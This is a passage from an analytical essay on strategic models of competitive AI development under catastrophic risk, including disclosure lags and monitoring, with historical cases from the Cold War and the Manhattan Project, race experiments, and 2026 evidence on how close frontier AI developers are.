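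A greater danger of disaster encourages restraint in this model, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a player cannot persuade its rival to keep waiting by threatening to respond later.

### How long progress can stay hidden

AI companies often use new systems internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds to its model a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals now see the capability only at deployment instead of immediately, and its profits and dangers also begin then.

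The lag gives a cheater time to build a lead. A firm that starts racing while the other paces gains (1 − g)L units of capability before the other finds out. The rival can then race too, but with both firms at full speed, the lead never closes.

With the numbers used above, the value of cheating is a weighted average of two figures from the table: the value of racing while the rival keeps pacing forever, and the value of both firms racing. The weight on both racing is e^(−(1.5 + λ)L). With no lag the weight is 1, so a cheater gets only what it would get if both firms raced. As the lag grows, the weight falls towards 0, and cheating becomes almost as profitable as if the rival never responded.

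At a hazard of 0.6, the two figures are 0.476 and 0.385. Cheating and pacing are both worth 0.4 when the weight on both firms racing is 0.83, which corresponds to a lag of about 0.09. If the lag is any longer, each firm gains by cheating and pacing breaks down.

| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
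| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The longest workable lag rises steeply with the hazard, from 0.09 at the lower hazard to 0.61 at the higher one. Two racing firms would increase their profits by about 9 percent during a lag of 0.09 and by 84 percent during a lag of 0.61. At the lower hazard, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small hidden lead is enough to make racing the better choice.

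These figures do not correspond to real reporting deadlines. The example assumes very impatient firms, whose discount rate is three times the rate at which racing firms' profits grow. If the discount rate r were 2 instead of 3, the longest lags would be about 0.14 and 0.98, because a firm considering cheating would give more weight to the later loss from a race.

Faster reporting can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it. In the model with a lag, both firms racing is still an equilibrium at every hazard. If one firm slows down alone when the two are level, it gives up profit without reducing the danger, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier. The firms still need a way to start pacing together, such as a public commitment.

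*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research. The evaluator could report a sudden acceleration before the resulting system reached the market. Rivals would then learn how fast the firm was moving, which is all the threat requires, without learning its methods.

Advanced AI could cause a disaster inside the company that built it, so the assumption that a system is harmless until deployment may not hold. Cheating would then be less attractive, because the cheater would face the danger before it earned any extra profit. But the danger would also begin before rivals could see the breach and respond.

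### Monitoring a decision to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which each firm advances at full speed until it decides to stop, after which it can never restart. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits from what they have built without further risk.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in any equilibrium neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival had already stopped there. Either firm can stop there first, knowing that the other will see this and follow. How far the race goes depends partly on how much profit a firm gains by getting ahead.

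Fudenberg and Koh then let the news that a firm has stopped reach its rival after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and the rival's continued progress keeps both in danger. If the news is too slow, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may continue until disaster strikes.

In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 0.5 per unit of time, and its rival's progress lowers it by 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1, so a disaster would strike after one unit of time on average. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average monitoring delay is longer than 15 units. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still go too far, because each would rather stop second, but the excess shrinks towards zero as monitoring gets faster.

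This tolerance for slow news depends on each firm being sure that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. In the same example, faster monitoring then has an unexpected effect:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
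|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Either stop together at the start or race until disaster |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.56 | May stop, and become more likely to as the delay shrinks |

When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof prolongs the danger by many months or years, so two rational firms may be willing to stop at an agreed time without it. When news travels somewhat faster, waiting adds less danger, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and neither stops. When news travels very fast, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

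This reversal occurs only over a narrow range of trust. With these numbers, each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational at between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster monitoring does not destroy restraint. Below about 5 percent, restraint fails at any monitoring speed, because a firm that stopped would almost certainly be stopping alone. The result supports building trust alongside monitoring, and is only a weak argument for keeping monitoring slow.

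The effect of risk on a race also depends on its source. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which existing technology remains dangerous after everyone has stopped. A higher level of this risk leaves firms with less future profit to protect, so they race for longer. Risk encourages them to stop when it would grow if they continued.

### Restraint without threats

Openness can also slow a race without anyone threatening to respond. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from the assumed 75 percent to about 4 percent.

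If all laboratories immediately published all their findings about capabilities, they would voluntarily choose a slower pace. None could get ahead by doing more research, because its rivals would advance equally. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, since every finding would move all of them forward.

In the earlier examples, publishing a method narrowed a gap and could make the race more dangerous, because the racers could still win by cutting safety afterward. When sharing is immediate and complete, racers gain nothing by going faster. But real releases are late and incomplete, and a laboratory that withheld even a few weeks of findings could regain a lead.

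A single laboratory that slows down reduces risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way in response. The model leaves out threats that could make rivals slow down further, since each laboratory sets its share of computing power for research once, for the whole period.

### Why the one-time models give a different answer

In the one-time models, telling two close rivals about each other's capability can lead both to cut back on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that are level with each other can hold back because each sees what the other is doing. Three assumptions account for most of the difference between these results.

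In the one-time models, South could lower its safety level without worrying about how North would respond next year, because the race would be over. In the dynamic models, a firm that abandons mutual restraint gains for a while but may lose the benefits of that restraint for as long as it stays in business.

Publication in the one-time models shows racers only a rival's fixed ability, whereas in the dynamic models it shows them how fast a rival is advancing, which is the behaviour each wants the other to restrain.

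In the dynamic models, a small lead also raises profits only slightly, instead of winning the whole prize as it does when the better performer always wins. A firm therefore needs time to build a lead worth having, and rivals can use that time to respond.

Repeating the one-time race shows how the temptation and the threat can exist together. Suppose two equally capable rivals, with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, expect to race for one new technology after another. Both take full precautions until one is caught cutting safety, and then both return permanently to the one-time equilibrium. Assume for simplicity that a disaster in one race does not prevent the next.

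| Decisiveness (m) | Average payoff per race with full precautions | Payoff from the best single cut in safety | Average payoff per race after restraint ends | Least value of the next race, relative to this one, that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 41% |

Each rival still gains from cutting safety, and gains more when the race is more decisive. But if the next race matters enough, the later loss outweighs the gain. Slow detection weakens the threat of that loss here too. If a cheater could cut safety in two races before its rival found out, the next race would have to be worth at least 51 percent as much as the current one for the threat to work when m is 6, and at least 64 percent when m is 20.

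Both results can therefore hold in the same race. Publishing capabilities can show close rivals how much they would gain by cutting safety, while regular reports on their behaviour give them a reason not to. They are likely to cut it anyway if a single breakthrough could settle the race before anyone responded, or if they already expect each other to race.

Both rivals are also likely to cut safety if they know that the current race is the last, as the one-time model predicts, because they have no future restraint to lose. If they know in advance which race will be last, a threat to end restraint can't deter them in the race before it, since restraint will end anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier race, back to the first. Mutual restraint survives in the repeated example only because neither rival knows which race will be last. Developers who believe that the first very powerful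 AI will decide the contest permanently may think that they are already in the last race.

Rivals might be able to tell from test scores that a laboratory is moving faster than it promised, but not whether it sped up by skipping safety work or by having a good idea. For mutual restraint to cover precautions as well as speed, they would need more direct evidence of each other's precautions, such as how long each system was tested before release.

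## Evidence from past races and from experiments

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four Cold War cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private capabilities. They rate how much risk the laggard took in each.

| Case | Gap | Capabilities | Laggard's risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Large | Private | High | The United States rapidly built long-range missiles |
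| Sputnik, 1957–1958 | Small | Public | High | The United States sped up its satellite programme |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1968 | Large | Public | Low | Most countries without nuclear weapons did not build them |
| South Africa's bomb, 1971–1991 | Small | Private | Low | South Africa built six bombs, and no rival raced to match it |

These four cases were chosen with their outcomes already known, and not from a full list of technology races. Other cases might have fitted the model less well, so these can illustrate it without confirming it. Most of the evidence is also about how fast a country moved or how much it built, whereas the model is about precautions.

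### The missile gap and Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But by 1961 the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders wanted to appear so far ahead that the United States would give up. Because the Soviets never proved their claims, American officials knew only that their country was probably behind, and they raced to catch up. In the paper's model, weak racers with private information also take risks because they know only that they are probably behind.

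The case fits the model only loosely, because the United States was actually ahead and had been misled. In the model, racers cannot bluff, and they are right about the range of capabilities their rivals might have. The case is better evidence for the simpler claim that overestimating a rival can start a race.

The timing also suggests that fear of being behind was not the main cause of the build-up. American officials learned in 1961 that they were not behind, which should have slowed the build-up if fear had been driving it, yet the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Historians also point to competition between the armed services, pressure from Congress and the wish for a force that could survive a surprise attack. Any of these could have kept production going after the fear had passed.

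Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. Each government already knew the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the launch. The first American satellite followed in January 1958. The model predicts that two racers who discover they are close will both cut their precautions.

The first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, exploded on the launch pad, which suggests haste. But the successful launch used an Army rocket that had first flown in 1956, so the quick response may have depended more on existing hardware than on skipped tests. A failed uncrewed launch is also very different from a disaster that harms both sides.

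The Apollo 1 fire and the crash of Soyuz 1 are signs that space races can be dangerous. Both happened in 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union were working to tight deadlines, though each killed only the country's own crew. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that is a weaker example because it happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

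The two cases also overlap, because the rocket that carried Sputnik was the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile. The launch publicly demonstrated the missile technology, and only the number of missiles remained secret. If capability is defined as the ability to build a missile instead of the number already built, the missile gap could move to a different row of the table.

### Countries that held back

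Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly by the size of the gap between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Countries without them can see that they are so far behind that racing would be futile, so they accept help with civilian technology instead. North Korea is an exception, which high enmity would explain in the model.

Besides the alliances and security guarantees already discussed, fear of punishment discouraged many countries from building a bomb. It was also too late to be first. A country considering a bomb in the 1970s would have been the sixth or later to build one, while in the model only the winner gets the prize. Countries that gave up their programmes also left the race, which the model does not allow.

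Emery-Xu and colleagues give Argentina and Brazil as examples of capable countries that chose not to race, but both developed uranium enrichment in secret and stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995 and 1998 respectively. Each was the other's main rival, and neither was far ahead. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's enrichment sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency.

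In the one-time models, openness between such close rivals would tempt both to take more risks. Here openness coincided with restraint, as the models of repeated choices would suggest, but may not have caused it. Both countries had returned to civilian rule and had serious debts, and better relations may have led to the openness.

South Africa is the weakest of the four cases. It built simple fission bombs from enriched uranium, similar in principle to the one dropped on Hiroshima, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it assembled its first "thermonuclear" weapon, meaning a hydrogen bomb, in 1979. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled all six.

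The correction affects the case because the table puts South Africa close to a capable leader. With six simple fission bombs, South Africa was far behind the superpowers, which had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and its neighbours had no means of building any. It therefore had hardly anyone to race, though secrecy may have prevented a harsher international response.

South Africa's secrecy was also incomplete. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and diplomatic pressure made the country abandon the test. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

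The Soviet biological weapons programme, which Emery-Xu and colleagues mention outside their four cases, is a better example of danger under secrecy. The Soviets were still racing against the United States after it gave up biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly date the leak to 1982. Unlike the missile and satellite cases, this was a failure of precautions that harmed outsiders. But Alibek blamed a missing air filter, and a worker can forget a filter even without pressure to work quickly.

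### Did the race for the atomic bomb become more decisive?

The race for the atomic bomb lasted long enough to show how behaviour changed as knowledge improved. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that decisiveness rose as scientists learned what a bomb would require, and that secrecy, spending and risk rose with it. Much of their evidence comes from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

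The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938 and published the result almost immediately. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. After Hahn's discovery, he asked other scientists to keep their findings quiet too, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Their paper of April 1939 showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Within about a week, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and begun a secret project.

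Secrecy could not have contained the idea of a nuclear chain reaction for long. Only two people are known to have thought of it in the six years before the news of fission. Within about a week of the news, according to Ord, three more had the idea independently.

How much uranium a bomb would need was much less clear. It depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going.

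| Date | Amount of uranium-235 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons | French paper in an open journal |
| March 1940 | About a pound or two | Secret memorandum to the British government |
| July 1941 | 10 kilograms | Secret British report |
| August 1945 | 64 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 80 percent | The Hiroshima bomb, which would have worked with less |

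As the estimates improved, the United States committed itself to building the bomb. It spent about $15 million on the work in the three years to late 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

Rising decisiveness is one explanation for this, but there is a simpler one. A critical mass of kilograms instead of tons meant that somebody could probably build a bomb during the war, which made the project worth joining whether or not a small lead would decide who finished first. The estimates of critical mass are mostly evidence about whether a bomb could be built in time, while decisiveness in the model concerns only the effect of a small lead.

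The timing of secrecy does not fit neatly either. Szilard asked for secrecy early in 1939, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent their memorandum of March 1940 to the government instead of a journal. At that point the estimates still differed by a factor of roughly 100,000. These scientists kept quiet because they feared a German bomb, long before they knew how to build one. But an American team published its discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, in 1940, and German scientists published theirs in 1942.

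Some uncertainty also lasted well beyond 1941. The British report of that year estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The strongest safety claim is about the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the decision to go ahead with the test as a sign of falling caution. They also write that American spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance, but give no figures.

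Ord gives a more favourable account. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the discussions, took the worry to a superior, and the physicists immediately made further calculations. These convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible.

Ord is more concerned that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and that the scientists who made them wanted the project to succeed. Similar experts made a serious error in 1954, when they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion in the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo. The bomb exploded with three times the expected force.

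Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a secret project, so it may be less safe than an open one even if its staff are equally careful. The information models leave out this risk.

The end of the war offers another test of the one-time models, in which a leader becomes more careful after learning that its only rival is far behind. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing. The United States was still fighting Japan and wanted the bomb whether or not Germany could build one. Learning that a race is over may therefore do little for safety if the technology is urgent for other reasons.

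### What secrecy protected and gave away

A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down. In the United States, Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurements. German scientists also tested graphite but wrongly concluded that it would not work, perhaps because their samples were impure. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

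Secrecy may have mattered less here than it appears. Soviet physicists had published accurate measurements in an American journal, *Physical Review*, in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Ord therefore doubts whether Fermi's results would have helped them.

The Soviets benefited little from their own discovery. They assumed that a reactor needed an even mixture of uranium and graphite, which works only with enriched uranium. They corrected the mistake after spies sent them Western research in 1943. In their plain-language account, Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case as an example of the randomness of research. The case also shows why publishing a method may help rivals less than one would expect from the catch-up examples, since a rival has to notice the method and understand its importance.

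Withholding the idea of a plutonium bomb probably achieved more. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a paper on it, and agreed to wait. The Soviet Union learned of the idea only in 1943, through spying.

However, rivals also learned from the silence. Georgy Flyorov was searching Western journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make in 1940 when he noticed that papers on fission were missing. He concluded that Western physicists were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to Ord, the Soviets had drawn a similar inference in 1940 from the disappearance of prominent names.

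Flyorov's reasoning was correct, but its effect is hard to measure because Soviet leaders had better sources. A spy in London, John Cairncross, had sent them a summary of the British report in September 1941. By early 1942 several spies had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were working on a bomb. The Soviet programme might have grown at the same time even if the journals had kept publishing as normal.

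In August 1945 the United States released the Smyth Report, an official history meant to separate what scientists could discuss from what they could not. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a buildup of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

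Before Hiroshima, governments had hesitated to spend heavily on an atomic bomb because it might prove impossible to build. The bombing revealed the most valuable secret, that such a weapon was possible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

### A race in the laboratory

Past races cannot show what the same racers would have done with different information. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time, but the most relevant experiment so far did not vary what the racers knew.

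*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on an online game in which pairs of people played rival companies. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

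A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. If they had chosen unsafe development every time, the chance of a setback was at its maximum, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Choosing it half the time halved that chance.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they made unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction.

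| Maximum chance of a setback | People analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The higher rate of unsafe choices may therefore be partly due to differences in who took part.

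The rules help explain why a higher risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe will tie and earn 59 units. One unsafe choice is enough to win outright. Even at the highest maximum risk, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player would earn about 99 units on average. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so a small cut in safety can be very profitable.

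The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the idea that racers cut precautions in response to each other, though the players could have had other reasons, such as wanting to punish a rival.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

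People who favour unsafe choices tend to end up ahead because those choices produce leads. This can hide any tendency of laggards to take more risks. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance and warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect.

The experiment is relevant to safety because players traded safety directly against speed. But every player could see the rival's progress, choices and accumulated risk. Without a comparison group that lacked this information, the results cannot show whether disclosure makes people more or less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disasters in the models hurt everyone.

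In a direct test, experimenters would give players different abilities at the start and randomly assign whether they could see each other's. The experimenters would also vary how much luck affected the result, and both players would lose their earnings if a disaster occurred. Comparing pairs with similar abilities to pairs with very different ones would show whether publication has the two opposing effects the models predict.

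Earlier contest experiments offer some support for the mechanisms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews these experiments and finds that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, as weak racers do in the models. People also tend to take more risks when the winner gets a larger share of the reward, a change that resembles higher enmity more than higher decisiveness.

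### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A public database scores each result on objective measures of quality, such as how detailed it is. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 of these results to study whether competition makes scientists careless.

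They first estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone had solved its structure, using its features to predict how many citations it would receive. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The proteins at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a close race, an increase of about 60 percent. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

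Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of why work on important proteins is lower in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, a good predictor of difficulty, the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth. The same lead scientists also did lower-quality work on their more important projects, so the difference is not due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins.

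They also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups whose job is to catalogue as many proteins as possible. These groups write papers about only 19 percent of their results, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about being first. The quality of their results fell less steeply as proteins became more important, and they seemed to spend slightly longer on important proteins than on others.

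In a survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought they faced more competition expected to work faster and carry out fewer quality checks. The randomization makes this stronger evidence of causation than the comparison between proteins.

Skipping quality checks resembles cutting safety more than working longer hours does, so these results support the basic trade-off in the race models. But the consequences are much milder than those of a disastrous experiment, which a society cannot fix by repeating the experiment with more care. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated total cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

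The biologists usually could not see how far their rivals had got, so their situation resembles a race with private information. They may also have imagined more competition than there was. iSchools, an association of university information schools, describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists overestimated both the chance of coming second, which they put at 27 percent, and how much they would lose by it. In the data on proteins, about 8 percent of results from ordinary laboratories involved a close race, though that counts only races in which the losing team had already submitted its result when the winner's came out.

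Teams that came second also lost less than they would in a winner-takes-all race. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work.

If scientists rush because they fear rivals who don't exist, a public register of who is working on what could calm many of them. It would also alert the few who really are in a close race. The models have the same trade-off, and the net effect would depend on how many scientists are in each group. None of these studies compared a field with such a register to one without it.

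### Contests with public rankings

Contests that display progress come closer to testing disclosure, but most of them measure effort. Yin and Wang's programmers set records more often when they could see each other's solutions, but neither they nor the treasure hunters studied by Lampert and colleagues were choosing how safe to be. The programmers could also copy the solutions they saw, so their faster progress does not isolate the effect of knowing a rival's position.

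A public leaderboard shows competitors' scores without revealing their methods. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied leaderboards in data-science contests on Kaggle. Seeing the scores can discourage some competitors and encourage others, but Lemus and Marshall estimated that, on average, a leaderboard increases the number of entries and improves the best result. If the product were dangerous, more attempts could mean more accidents.

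Weightlifting provides evidence about risk as well as effort. Lifters choose the weight of each attempt while the current ranking is public, and a heavier weight can earn a better place but is more likely to end in failure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far down the ranking took less. This matches the prediction that competitors who are behind take more risk when the visible gap is small than when it is large. However, a lifter who fails does not harm anyone else's chances.

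## Disclosure and decisiveness in AI development in 2026

In the models, the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how close the racers are and how much a small lead is worth, which is called decisiveness. Nobody has measured decisiveness in AI, but there is evidence on three related questions that are easy to confuse: whether more spending reliably produces a more capable system, whether the leading developers are close, and whether the first developer to reach a very powerful system keeps its advantage.

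Two companies may get predictable results from their spending and still be level, and a company with a clear lead may gain little from it because rivals soon catch up.

### What spending buys

Developers train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, called a token. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards good results.

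The usual measure of pretraining is loss, the average negative log probability the model assigns to each token in text it has not seen. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Loss usually falls predictably as developers add computing power and data. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In their 2022 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a lead to be decisive in these conditions, when developers can make progress by applying more computing power to known algorithms.

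OpenAI's record is less regular. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore seems to have come after pretraining, especially from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is due to how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text for the test.

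Developers have also found it hard to predict which stage of training would produce gains. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence in January 2025 that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Less than two years later, pretraining was again an important source of OpenAI's gains.

The size of a training run is an imperfect guide too. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Spending may still have mattered, because companies also use computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

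This evidence fits a moderately decisive race better than one with even odds or a certain winner, but it cannot establish whether m is 2 or 10.

### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which uses a statistical model to place systems and tests on the same scale. In the model, a system scores near zero on a test much too hard for it and near 100 percent on one much too easy, with a smooth rise in between. Researchers can then compare systems that never took the same tests.

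Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the leading models of 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
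| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days before o3 took it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 5 points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress.

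To take an invented figure, suppose that a developer could gain three months, or 3.5 points, by dropping all its safety work. That gain equals one unit of capability in the models, so a 5-point lead is a gap of 1.4 units. If the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, a leader with that gap can take full precautions, but once its rival draws level, neither side takes any. If m is only 2, so that luck matters more, level rivals with an enmity of 0.9 keep all their precautions. News of the tie would therefore be very dangerous in a highly decisive race but fairly harmless in one with a lot of luck.

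Real scores are also less precise than the public information the models assume. The range for Gemini 3 Pro's score is about 7 points wide, twice what a developer in this example could gain by abandoning safety. Companies that read the index know roughly which developers are in the leading group but may not know which one is ahead.

Other developers, including some that release their models' weights, trail the leaders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, warns against measuring the gap with a single set of tests. Developers concentrate on whichever tests are currently popular, so the gap may appear to close on an old set only because the leaders have moved on to harder tasks.

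### Whether being first lasts

So far, being first has brought only temporary advantages. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and Google DeepMind held the index record less than seven months later. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes it as an unusually large jump. But by November, OpenAI's best released model matched Anthropic's.

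A lead could last longer if AI systems helped their developer build better ones. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent, because progress also depends on ideas, experiments and computing power. If the leader had a 20 percent speed-up and its rival had none, the leader would gain about 2.4 months each year. If AI doubled the leader's overall speed, the leader would gain 12 months each year.

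The speed-up may already be larger and could keep growing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Researchers need evidence from inside the companies to measure that, so outsiders know little about the figure that matters most for a lasting lead.

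Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively favoured publishing capabilities at least in the early, uncertain stages of development, so whether their view applies now depends on how much of the race is left. If transformative AI is still decades away, today's leads should matter little to the final result. But many forecasts now predict it sooner than they used to. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047.

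Forecasters still disagree widely, partly because they define the goal differently. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happened this century. Their median answer was 2050. In November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "minimal AGI" was more than 50 percent likely before 2028. A developer who shares Legg's view has more reason to treat a four-month lead as decisive, even though it may not be.

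### What developers publish and withhold

Leading companies publish test scores and system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They usually keep their training methods secret, and several also withhold the weights of their strongest models. They may use a new model internally for months before the public learns about it.

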